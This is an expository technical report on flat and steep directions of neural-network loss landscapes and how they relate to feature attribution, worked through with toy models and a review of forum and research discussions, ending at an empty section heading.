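# Flat minima and feature attribution in trained neural networks

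## Loss landscapes, flat directions and feature attribution

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make its outputs fit a set of examples. Near the values where training stops, some combinations of parameters can change a lot with almost no effect on the fit. These are called flat directions. Along a steep direction, even a small change makes the fit noticeably worse. Feature attribution, a separate area of machine learning, scores each part of an input by its contribution to a single prediction, such as a diagnosis from a scan. The question connecting the two subjects is whether flat or steep directions are related to the features a network relies on. Answering it requires care with the words "flat" and "feature", which both have more than one meaning.

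### The loss and its curvature

Let $\theta$ stand for all $p$ parameters together and $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. The training data are $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its target. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write the training loss as an average penalty,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

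where $\ell$ measures how far an output is from its target, often as the squared difference. The loss landscape is this quantity regarded as a surface over all possible settings of $\theta$. With two parameters one can draw it, using the loss as height above a plane.

Sun and colleagues draw it for about the smallest network there is, which multiplies its input by $w$ and the result by $v$. With a single training example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is

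$$L(v,w)=(vw-1)^2.$$

It is zero at $(1,1)$, at $(2,\tfrac12)$, and everywhere else on the hyperbola $vw=1$.

At a minimum $\theta^*$ the first derivatives of the loss vanish, so the second derivatives decide how fast the loss rises nearby. The Hessian $H$ is the $p\times p$ matrix of these second derivatives, with $\partial^2L/\partial\theta_j\partial\theta_k$ in row $j$ and column $k$. For a small step $\delta$,

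$$L(\theta^*+\delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

which is the many-variable form of the familiar $\tfrac12L''\delta^2$. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction $u$ that $H$ merely stretches, $Hu=\lambda u$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Because $H$ is symmetric, it has $p$ eigenvectors at right angles to one another. A step of length $s$ along one of them raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, so a large $\lambda$ marks a steep direction and a $\lambda$ at or near zero marks a flat one.

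In the toy network at $(1,1)$, all four entries of the Hessian equal 2. The eigenvalue is 4 in the direction that increases $v$ and $w$ equally, and 0 in the direction that increases $v$ and decreases $w$ by the same amount. A step of length 0.1 in the first direction raises the loss from 0 to 0.0214, close to the 0.02 predicted from the eigenvalue, while a step of the same length in the second direction raises it to 0.000025.

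That last figure is not quite zero because the step follows a straight line while the hyperbola curves away from it. Where the curvature is zero, the behaviour of the loss depends on higher derivatives, as Grosse explains in the lecture notes *Taylor Approximations*. People often also call a direction "flat" when its curvature is small but not zero. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, calls these directions "sloppy" and reserves "dead" for directions along which the sensitivity of the model's predictions falls to zero as the parameters approach an exact fit.

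The number used to compare minima is usually called sharpness. Most authors use either the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, or the sum of its eigenvalues, the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, match each measure to a way of perturbing the parameters. A perturbation of length $s$ in the worst possible direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12s^2\lambda_{\max}$. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction raises it by about $\tfrac12s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/p$ on average, where $p$ is the number of parameters. The two measures can rank minima differently. For example, a minimum with eigenvalues 4, 0 and 0 has a larger top eigenvalue than one with eigenvalues 2, 2 and 2, but a smaller trace.

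### Why solutions form a ridge

A network fits its training data exactly when $f_\theta(x_i)=y_i$ for all $N$ examples, which gives $N$ equations in $p$ unknown parameters. Each equation normally removes one dimension, as $vw=1$ reduces a plane to a curve, so $N$ equations leave $p-N$ dimensions. Cooper (2018) proved a precise version of this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. If the network has more parameters than training examples, varies smoothly with its parameters and can fit the data exactly, its zero-loss settings form a smooth surface of dimension $p-N$, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. At a typical point of the surface, the Hessian has $N$ positive eigenvalues and $p-N$ zeros.

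The zeros have a concrete meaning. Let $g_i$ be the vector of derivatives of the network's output on example $i$ with respect to the parameters. For squared error and an exact fit, the curvature along a unit direction $u$ is

$$u^{\top}Hu=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i\cdot u)^2.$$

The full Hessian contains another term, but Grosse points out that each example's contribution to it is multiplied by the first derivative of the loss on that example, which is zero when the fit is exact. The curvature along a direction is then a sum of squares, which is zero only if every square is zero. So a direction has zero curvature exactly when a small step along it leaves the output on every training example unchanged to first order.

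A ridge is a connected set of equally good parameter settings. The name fits a plot where height represents quality of fit; if height represents loss, the same set is a valley floor. From any point on a ridge, the parameters can change continuously without worsening the fit, which is impossible at an isolated minimum. Cooper's theorem gives the dimension of the solution set but does not show that the set is connected. The hyperbola $vw=1$, for example, consists of two separate ridges, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative.

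Spare neurons can connect separate regions of minima. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their weights, changes the parameter setting but not the function the network computes. In the smallest network able to fit the data, these reordered copies can be isolated points. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that adding one neuron to each layer connects them all. In a network with one hidden layer, if the spare neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights have no effect and can change gradually until they match those of another neuron, A. The two neurons then compute the same value, so A's outgoing weight can be transferred gradually to the spare neuron while the sum of their outgoing weights stays fixed. A is now the spare neuron, and repeating these steps can reorder the layer without raising the loss at any point.

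Mode connectivity is the finding that paths of low loss connect separately trained networks, even when their parameters are far apart. The report later covers how researchers find these paths and whether the networks at the two ends use the same cues.

### Features and attribution scores

The word "feature" has two meanings. An input feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. An internal feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input and uses later, such as the presence of an edge in an image or the topic of a paragraph. The second meaning can be very broad. In *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, for instance, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) call the whole list of values in a layer its "feature vector", whether or not any of the values has a recognisable meaning.

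Feature attribution concerns input features. Let $F(x)$ be one output of a trained network, say its score for the class "cat", with the parameters held fixed. The simplest attribution to input feature $j$ is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(x),$$

which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that feature. Gradient times input weights this response by the feature's actual value:

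$$x_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

Both use the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, to the actual input:

$$(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Its scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property known as completeness.

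The function $F(x_1,x_2)=7x_1+x_2^2$ equals 16 at the point $(1,3)$. Its derivatives are $7$ and $2x_2$, so the gradient scores are 7 and 6, which rank the first input slightly higher. Gradient times input gives $1\times7=7$ and $3\times6=18$, which rank the second input much higher. These two scores sum to 25, more than the function's output. Integrated gradients from a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives 7 and 9, which sum to 16. The three methods give different scores even for this simple function, so any claim about "the important features" depends partly on the choice of score.

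### Three kinds of flat direction

All three scores come from derivatives with respect to the input, whereas flatness concerns how the loss changes as the parameters vary. How a move along a flat direction affects an attribution therefore depends on how it changes the function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) sorts loss-preserving changes by whether the preservation holds for all inputs, for a given batch of data, or only on average over a distribution.

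A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's parameters that leaves its output the same on every possible input. The standard example uses ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights going into one such neuron and halving all the weights coming out doubles the neuron's value but leaves the next layer's input unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) applies this rescaling to a whole layer with an arbitrary positive factor. Varying the factor continuously from 1 traces a curve of constant loss. Swapping two neurons is also a parameter symmetry, but it jumps from one parameter setting to another, so it gives no flat direction.

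Since the function of $x$ is unchanged, its derivatives are too, so the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all keep their values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, a property it calls implementation invariance. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the layers by their own rules, can violate it.

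A network's internal features can change even when its output does not. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles the neuron's value but leaves the output the same. In a network whose layers are all linear, any invertible mixture of the hidden values works as well as the original values if the next layer undoes the mixing. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, therefore warn against interpreting the raw size of individual weights or gradients in ReLU networks.

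Moving the weights along a data-dependent flat direction leaves the model's outputs unchanged on the training data but can change them on other inputs. Suppose an image model adds a term $w_cx_c$ to its output, where $x_c$ is the brightness of one corner pixel, and this pixel is black, $x_c=0$, in every training image. Then $w_c$ can take any value without affecting the training loss. On a new image where the pixel is white, $x_c=1$, the term adds $w_c$ to the output.

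The gradient score for the corner pixel is $w_c$ on every image, so it is arbitrary on training and new images alike. Gradient times input is $0\times w_c=0$ on the training images, and integrated gradients from a black baseline is also zero there, but both are arbitrary on images where the corner is not black. On other data sets, these two scores can be arbitrary even on training images, because the training outputs determine the function's value at $N$ points but not its slope there, and all three scores depend on slopes.

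In a large network, most flat directions are of this data-dependent kind. Suppose a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, whose only parameters are the 79,400 connecting weights, fits 1,000 images exactly under squared error. Each image imposes ten equations, one per output, so the Hessian has at most 10,000 positive eigenvalues and at least 69,400 zeros. Rescaling accounts for 100 of those zeros, one for each hidden neuron. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no symmetries besides rescaling and reordering, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on at the same boundary. The remaining flat directions can therefore all change the network's output on some inputs outside the training data. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) prove in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* that networks with identical behaviour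 have identical loss, but the converse does not hold.

Finally, a direction can be flat on average over the data but not for every example, because the training loss is a mean. For example, a parameter $c$ might multiply an input $z$, such as an indicator for a very rare word, that equals 1 in one of $N=1{,}000{,}000$ training examples and 0 in the rest. If $c$ increases by 1 from an exact fit, the prediction and the gradient-times-input score of $z$ both increase by 1 for that one example. Its squared error rises from 0 to 1, but the training loss rises by only a millionth. The curvature along $c$ is $2/N=0.000002$, so the direction is very flat by any ordinary threshold.

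Changes in the loss on different training points can also cancel exactly. Suppose two training points have the same input, $x=1$, but targets 0 and 1, the model is $wx$, and the loss is the absolute error. For any $w$ between 0 and 1, the losses on the two points are $w$ and $1-w$, so their average is always one half. Moving $w$ from 0 to 1 turns a model that ignores its input into one that outputs it unchanged, and raises the gradient score from 0 to 1 without changing the average loss. The directions in these two examples are not parameter symmetries, and moving along them changes the training outputs.

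### The question

A direction in parameter space is a change to the network, an input feature is a piece of the data, and an internal feature is a value computed on the way to the output. These belong to different spaces, so asking whether a feature "is" a flat direction makes no sense until we connect them through the network's use of the feature. To do this, we can move the parameters from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*+su$ along a unit direction $u$ and measure how much the loss rises and how much the feature's attribution changes, or, for an internal feature, how much its value or its effect on the output changes.

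A feature lies along steep directions if changing how the network uses it requires parameter changes that sharply raise the loss. It lies along flat directions if that use can change substantially while the loss stays the same. It lies along neither if the curvature along these parameter changes has no regular relation to the feature's importance. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) poses a related question about features still forming during training, and treats it as central to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

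There are reasons to expect each answer. If many training predictions depend on a feature, disturbing its use should raise the loss considerably, which suggests steep directions. A feature that has a ready substitute, or that serves only a few examples, can gain or lose influence with little effect on the loss, which suggests flat ones. Rescaling supports "neither". The toy network computes $f(x)=x$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(2,\tfrac12)$, and every gradient attribution agrees, but by either measure its sharpness is 4 at the first point and 8.5 at the second. The same discrepancy underlies a long dispute over whether flat minima explain generalisation, meaning good performance on new data.

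## A linear model with a duplicated input

Rescaling can give one function several different sharpness values. The reverse also happens: models with exactly the same curvature can compute different functions, and three parameters are enough to show it. Let a model predict a number from three inputs,

$$f=\theta_1a+\theta_2b+\theta_3c,$$

when the correct target is $y=2a+b$. Over the training data every input has zero mean, $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, and their mean squares are $E[a^2]=1$ and $E[b^2]=0.25$, where $E$ stands for the average over training examples. The input $c$ is a copy of $a$, equal to it in every training example, as when a table records the same length in two columns. The loss is

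$$L=\tfrac12E\big[(f-y)^2\big],$$

where the factor one half only serves to cancel a factor of 2 in the curvature.

### The Hessian as a table of overlaps

Differentiating the loss twice gives a simple rule. The Hessian entry for two parameters is the average product of the two inputs they multiply. This average product measures how much the two inputs overlap, so the whole Hessian is a table of overlaps:

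$$H=\begin{pmatrix}E[a^2]&E[ab]&E[ac]\\E[ab]&E[b^2]&E[bc]\\E[ac]&E[bc]&E[c^2]\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0.25&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2, 0.25 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, which raises the weights on $a$ and $c$ together. The eigenvalue 0.25 belongs to the weight on $b$ alone. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$, which moves weight from $c$ to $a$ and doesn't change the output as long as $a$ and $c$ are equal.

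A unit step along the top eigenvector raises both weights by $1/\sqrt2$, which changes the output by $\sqrt2\,a$. This change has mean square 2, so the top eigenvalue is 2, although $a$ has a mean square of only 1. Without the column $c$, the eigenvalues would be 1 and 0.25. Adding a copy therefore creates a flat direction and doubles the largest curvature.

The target $y$ appears nowhere in the table, so the eigenvalues cannot depend on how much the model relies on an input. If the target were $b$ alone, the weights $(0,1,0)$ would fit exactly and the model would ignore $a$ and $c$, but the Hessian would be the same. The steepest direction would still involve only the weights on the two unused inputs, while the weight on $b$, the only input the model used, would have an eigenvalue of 0.25.

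The eigenvalues also depend on the inputs' units and means. Recording $b$ in units half as large doubles its values and halves its fitted weight. The function and gradient times input stay the same, but the eigenvalue for $b$ rises from 0.25 to 1 and its gradient score falls from 1 to 0.5. If $a$ and its copy had a mean of 3 with the same spread around it, their mean square would be 10 and the top eigenvalue would be 20.

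### Four models that fit exactly

Written out, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_3-2)^2+\tfrac18(\theta_2-1)^2.$$

The loss is zero whenever $\theta_2=1$ and $\theta_1+\theta_3=2$, so the solutions form a line. The table below lists four points on this line. The last two columns give the mean squared error on new data where $c$ varies independently of $a$, first if the correct rule is $2a+b$ and then if it is $2c+b$.

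| Weights $(\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3)$ | Gradient score of $a$ | Gradient score of $c$ | Sum of the two | New error, rule $2a+b$ | New error, rule $2c+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1,0)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| $(1,1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $(0,1,2)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| $(5,1,-3)$ | 5 | −3 | 2 | 18 | 50 |

In a linear model, the gradient score of an input is its weight. The score of $a$ can therefore be 2, 1, 0 or 5 in models that make identical predictions on the training data. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline multiply these weights by the value of $a$, so their scores for $a$ vary across the models in the same proportions. Only the joint gradient score of $a$ and $c$ stays at 2.

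The point on the ridge where training stops depends on the initial weights. Gradient descent gives $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ identical updates because they multiply identical inputs, so the difference between them never changes. Starting from all zeros, it reaches $(1,1,1)$, which splits the credit equally between the two copies. Starting from $(4,0,-4)$, it reaches $(5,1,-3)$.

Now let $c$ vary independently of $a$, again with zero mean and mean square 1, while the correct target remains $2a+b$. On the ridge $\theta_1-2=-\theta_3$, so the error on an example is

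$$f-y=(\theta_1-2)a+\theta_3c=\theta_3(c-a).$$

Its mean square is $\theta_3^2(1+1)=2\theta_3^2$, which gives 0, 2, 8 and 18 for the four models. Always predicting zero would give 4.25, so two of the four do worse. The models have the same Hessian, so any measure of curvature, such as the trace or the largest eigenvalue, is the same for all four.

No other property of the training loss can tell us which of these models generalise better either. If the correct rule were $2c+b$, the training data would be the same, but the errors on new data would be $2\theta_1^2$ and the best model would be $(0,1,2)$. Choosing between the rules requires new data or prior knowledge of what the columns mean. On the new data, the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1, 0.25 and 1, so no direction is flat and the loss has a single minimum instead of a ridge.

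A near copy behaves much like an exact one. Suppose that in training $c$ equals $a$ plus independent noise with mean square 0.01. The zero eigenvalue becomes about 0.005, and only $(2,1,0)$ fits exactly. Moving to $(1,1,1)$ still halves the score of $a$ and raises the loss to just 0.005, about a quarter of one per cent of 2.125, the loss with all weights at zero.

### From inputs to features

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but near an exact fit its loss has the same structure. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, worked this out in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research appears. Write $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for the first and second derivatives of one example's loss with respect to the network's output. The chain rule gives

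$$H_{jk}=E\left[\ell''\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_k}\right]+E\left[\ell'\,\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k}\right].$$

The second term is zero at an exact fit, and $\ell''$ is 1 for the halved squared error, so only the average product of two derivatives remains. Each derivative $\partial f/\partial\theta_j$ is a function of the input $x$, and these functions replace the $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the linear model. McDougall and colleagues treat these derivatives as the network's features.

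Their own example is $f=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\cos x$, whose three features are the constant 1, $x$ and $\cos x$. How much these overlap, and so whether there is a nearly flat direction, depends on the training inputs as well as the formula. If the inputs are $-1$, 0 and 1, the cosine varies little and nearly duplicates the constant. The eigenvalues are then about 1.50, 0.67 and 0.03, and the smallest corresponds to a nearly flat direction. If the inputs spread evenly over a full cycle from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, no two features overlap, the eigenvalues are about 3.29, 1 and 0.5, and no direction is nearly flat.

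The eigenvectors sort the features into independent combinations. For a unit eigenvector $u$, define

$$\varphi_u(x)=\sum_ju_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}(x),$$

the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as the parameters move along $u$. Its mean square over the training data is the eigenvalue of $u$, and the combinations for two different eigenvectors have an average product of zero, which is what "orthogonal" means here. A large eigenvalue therefore goes with a large combination that is independent of the others. A zero eigenvalue means that some combination is zero on every training example, so at least one of the features is redundant. In the linear model the three combinations are $(a+c)/\sqrt2$, $b$ and $(a-c)/\sqrt2$. The last is zero throughout training, and it is exactly the contrast on which the four solutions disagree once $c$ varies separately.

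McDougall and colleagues concluded that the number and size of a network's independent features determine how broad its minimum is, at least as far as second derivatives describe it. They were interested in breadth because of the hypotheses that training finds broad minima more easily and that networks in broad minima generalise better. The linear model supports their account of breadth but not the hypothesis about generalisation, since its four solutions are equally broad.

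Redundant features also arise without duplicated inputs. In the smallest network, $f=vwx$, the derivatives $wx$ and $vx$ both equal $x$ at $v=w=1$, so its Hessian has the same pattern as the entries for $a$ and $c$ in the linear model. Moving along this network's flat direction doesn't change any attributions, because the direction comes from a parameter symmetry, but moving weight from $c$ to $a$ in the linear model changes both the attributions and the predictions on new data. The Hessian alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of flat direction a model has.

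### Flatness as lost information

A few months earlier, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) had analysed the same matrix in terms of the training examples. Hebbar calls $g_i$, the vector of derivatives of the output on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, a behavioural gradient. It is perpendicular to the surface of parameter settings that keep the output on that example fixed. Each example usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, but if two of these surfaces are parallel where they meet, the second example removes none, and the set can have more than the usual $p-N$ dimensions.

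Under squared error, the number of positive Hessian eigenvalues at an exact fit equals the number of linearly independent vectors $g_i$. If the $g_i$ are the columns of a matrix, each row lists one parameter's derivative across all the examples. Hebbar counts the independent columns and McDougall and colleagues count the independent rows, so their results agree, because the two counts are equal for any matrix.

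Hebbar attributes dependent columns to the network discarding information. If two inputs produce identical values at some intermediate layer, they also produce identical values at every later layer, so their behavioural gradients can differ only in the parameters before that layer. ReLU neurons strengthen the effect because when one is off, its output and the derivatives with respect to its incoming weights are zero.

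A single neuron shows how this works. Let

$$f(x)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+e)+d,$$

with training inputs $-2$, $-1$ and 1 and targets 0, 0 and 1. The setting $v=w=1$, $e=d=0$ fits exactly. The neuron is off for both negative inputs, so both have the same behavioural gradient, which is 1 for $d$ and 0 for everything else. Three examples then impose only two independent constraints on four parameters and leave two flat directions, where the usual count would leave one.

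One of the two is the familiar rescaling of $v$ against $w$ and $e$, and the other moves the point where the neuron switches on. Changing $w$ to 0.6 and $e$ to 0.4 still gives 0, 0 and 1 on the training inputs, but the output at $x=0.5$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the gradient score at the training input $x=1$ falls from 1 to 0.6. Because the neuron gives the same output at $-2$ and $-1$, the function can change between the training points, and the attributions change with it.

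Two commenters on Hebbar's post disputed the term "information loss". One pointed out that linearly dependent data points could equally be called redundant, in which case there was no information to lose. The duplicated input is an example, because its flat direction exists only because $c$ adds no information beyond $a$ in the training data, and the model has no intermediate layer that could discard information. The other commenter warned that if "losing information" just means failing to distinguish some inputs, the claim nearly restates that the behavioural gradients are dependent. Hebbar replied that low rank strongly suggests information loss but does not prove it.

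His experiments gave the idea little support. In networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, the dimension of a solution set was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. In an update of 19 May 2022, he added that networks with more spare parameters were less likely to reach solutions with extra flat directions. He guessed that less flat solutions become easier to find as parameters are added. Generalisation also became more consistent from run to run with more parameters, which the theory did not explain.

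Hebbar later retracted the central claim of his post and judged that the post as a whole had not held up well. He no longer thought that exact degeneracy in ReLU networks mattered for practical networks. An approximate version of the claim seemed salvageable to him, but he doubted its value. The retraction applies to his own argument about information loss, not to the derivation by McDougall and colleagues, to which critics raised separate objections.

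### Objections to the derivation

The main critic, who posts as carboniferous_umbraculum, objected in the comments on McDougall and colleagues' post that the formula assumes a single output and a convenient loss. With several outputs, $\partial f/\partial\theta_j$ is a list of numbers, and $\ell''$ becomes a matrix that can have cross terms between outputs. Bushnaq asked whether any loss used in practice has such terms. Without them, he argued, the loss would only weight some outputs' features more than others'. The critic then conceded that the point mattered less than he first thought.

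He may have conceded too much. Classifiers usually produce a raw score for each class, convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, and train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the second derivatives of this loss with respect to the raw scores are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.09&-0.09\\-0.09&0.09\end{pmatrix},$$

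so the cross terms are as large as the diagonal ones. Adding the same amount to both scores changes the outputs but not the loss, and a direction that does this is flat whatever features it involves. Hebbar had noticed the problem in the discussion of his own post. His way round it was to count the probabilities, rather than the raw scores, as the network's output.

Cross-entropy also weights examples unevenly. With two classes, its second derivative with respect to the difference between the scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This equals 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.001 when $p=0.999$, so one borderline example can count as much as 250 confident ones with gradients of the same size. The term in $\ell'$ also never fully vanishes, because the loss would reach zero only with infinite scores. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were unsure what happens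 when that term remains.

A second complaint concerned the cosine example, which is linear in its parameters, so its features don't depend on the parameter values. In a deeper network they do. For $f=vwx$, both features are $x$ at $(1,1)$ but $x/2$ and $2x$ at $(2,\tfrac12)$, which is why the two settings differ in sharpness. Bushnaq answered that the derivation treats the network as one large linear layer, which is accurate only for very small changes in the parameters, and that a broader theory would have to work layer by layer. The post proposes doing this by finding independent combinations of the neuron values within each layer, and later interpretability methods developed from that proposal.

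The critic's third objection, which they thought more important than the form of the loss, was that "feature" might mean only "an entry of the gradient". Bushnaq said he was using the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's definition, a function from the network's input to the value of some neuron or linear combination of neurons. The two definitions agree for last-layer weights, because the derivative of the output with respect to such a weight is the value of the neuron it multiplies. They can differ for weights in earlier layers. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the derivative with respect to a first-layer weight is the product of that weight's input and the neuron's outgoing weight when the neuron is on, and zero when it is off. There may be no neuron with that value. The eigenvectors mix both kinds of derivative, so a steep direction may not correspond to anything an interpretability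 researcher would recognise as a feature.

The same critic also doubted that such general calculus could reveal much about deep learning, since it applies to any smooth function. The linear model partly supports this doubt, because redundant features, flat directions and arbitrary weights all occur in ordinary regression, where statisticians call the problem collinearity. Bushnaq himself described the derivation as only "a suggestive hint" that average products are the right way to measure whether features are independent.

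Interest in the approach has since faded. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a later forum post, argues that the informative part of the Hessian is the matrix of derivatives $\partial f/\partial\theta_j$, which researchers can study without using the loss. A reply to that post points out that second derivatives cannot distinguish between minima with zero curvature. The losses $w^4$ and $w^6$ both have zero curvature at $w=0$, but $w^4$ stays below one millionth only up to about $w=0.03$, and $w^6$ up to $w=0.1$. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such minima, measures the difference. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* calls the older picture, in which Hessian eigenvalues fully control learning, "largely-defunct".

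### Wentworth's ridge experiment

If steep directions correspond to what a network has learned, two networks trained on the same data should have steep directions that match in some way. Comparing them directly is impossible when the networks have different parameters. *The Pragmascope Idea* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed a four-step experiment that compares them through the data. Wentworth's broader aim was to test whether different learning systems arrive at the same concepts.

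1. Train two networks with different architectures to zero loss on the same data.
2. In the first network, find the steepest directions at the solution, which are the directions across the ridge where it is narrowest. For each one, work out what small change to the training data would move the trained parameters that way.
3. Work out how the same change to the data would move the parameters of the second network.
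4. Check whether this movement lies along the narrowest directions of the second network's ridge. Wentworth predicted that it approximately would.

The formula behind steps 2 and 3 follows from the condition that the parameters remain at a minimum as the data change. Suppose the inputs of example $n$ change by $dx_n$ while its target stays fixed. The parameters then move by a $d\theta$ that satisfies

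$$\Big(\sum_n\ell''_n\,g_n g_n^{\top}\Big)d\theta=-\sum_n\ell''_n\,g_n\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\cdot dx_n\right).$$

The bracket on the left is the Hessian, up to a factor of $N$. On the right, $\partial f/\partial x_n$ is the list of gradient attributions for example $n$, so the formula relates curvature in parameter space to attribution in input space. The bracket multiplies any flat component of $d\theta$ to zero, so the equation determines only the movement across the ridge.

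The linear model shows what the test can detect. If both $a$ and $c$ shrink by one per cent in every example and the targets stay the same, the combined weight $\theta_1+\theta_3$ must rise from 2 to about 2.02 to compensate, which moves the weights along the steepest direction. This holds for all four solutions, so the prediction succeeds.

Many other data changes would move a given model in the same way, but they may not carry over to other models as well. If we measure the size of a data change by its sum of squares, the smallest change that raises the combined weight of the model $(2,1,0)$ by 0.05 lowers $a$ by $0.02a$ and $b$ by $0.01a$ in each example and leaves $c$ alone. This change is proportional to the model's own gradient scores. It raises the combined weight of $(0,1,2)$ by only 0.01 and that of $(5,1,-3)$ by 0.11. The models move by different amounts because they rely on different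 inputs, but they all move along the steepest direction. Wentworth's prediction concerns only the direction, so it still holds.

Bushnaq, commenting on Wentworth's post, read the experiment as a search for the change in the data that strengthens one feature without affecting the others. He expected the prediction to hold often, because networks trained on similar tasks tend to learn similar features. He also wondered whether retraining on the altered data would make the chosen feature more prominent, and how large the change could be before this stopped working.

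Another commenter doubted that the data changes would look like real data. He suggested that the steepest direction probably controls the average output. If every training image has a white background, a network could use any combination of the white pixels as a constant term, and nothing would make a second network use the same one. A data change made for the first network would then alter pixels that the second doesn't use. The linear model has the same weakness, since the smallest change for $(2,1,0)$ leaves $c$ unchanged and so has little effect on a model that relies on $c$.

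Networks that compute the same function can have different Hessians, as $f=vwx$ does at different values of $v$ and $w$ with the same product. Another objection, that similar Hessians are unsurprising in two networks with zero loss because they already behave alike on the training data, is therefore too strong for networks in general. It does apply to the four linear models, which pass the test on direction whichever copy of the input they use.

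Wentworth tried the experiment on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. He reported that a handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated all the effects, and that the phenomenon he predicted was not very relevant. If the classifier used cross-entropy, the factor $p(1-p)$ would explain much of this, because it gives borderline images far more weight than confident ones. The commenter who raised the white-background objection suggested reweighting the images, but Wentworth spent little time on that before turning to models that generate images from a short list of numbers.

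There he asked in which directions each generated image could change when those numbers changed slightly. The directions were roughly the same for two separately trained models when both produced approximately the same image. Wentworth described this as rough heuristic testing and said it had little connection to the breadth of minima or to what happens inside the networks.

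## What the steepest directions encode in image classifiers

When Wentworth tried his experiment on handwritten digits, a few misclassified or barely correct images dominated the result. Such images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) found that the steepest directions in their small classifiers were the ones that move this boundary.

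### Why steep directions should move the boundary

For two classes, let $s(x)$ be the difference between the class scores, so that the boundary lies where $s=0$. Let $\nabla s$ be the vector of derivatives of $s$ with respect to the parameters. Leaving out the term that vanishes at an exact fit, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

$$H\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla s(x_i)\,\nabla s(x_i)^{\top},$$

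where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the weighting that favours borderline examples over confident ones. Unless their gradients are much smaller, the examples near the boundary therefore supply most of the curvature, and the steepest directions lean towards $\nabla s$ at those examples.

A step along $\nabla s$ is also the fastest way to change the score difference, and changing it at a boundary point moves the boundary. With a single input $x$, a small parameter step $d\theta$ shifts the boundary point by

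$$dx=-\frac{\nabla s\cdot d\theta}{\partial s/\partial x}.$$

Sabanayagam and colleagues argue from a different formula. Let $A_i(x)$ be the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at $x$ and the $i$-th eigenvector. At an exact minimum, a unit step along that gradient raises the training loss by about $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_iA_i(x)^2$, so the increase is large if the gradient points along steep eigenvectors. But the formula holds for any $x$, so it does not by itself imply that boundary points are the ones whose gradients align with steep eigenvectors. Sabanayagam and colleagues support that claim mainly with experiments.

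### Comparing gradients with eigenvectors

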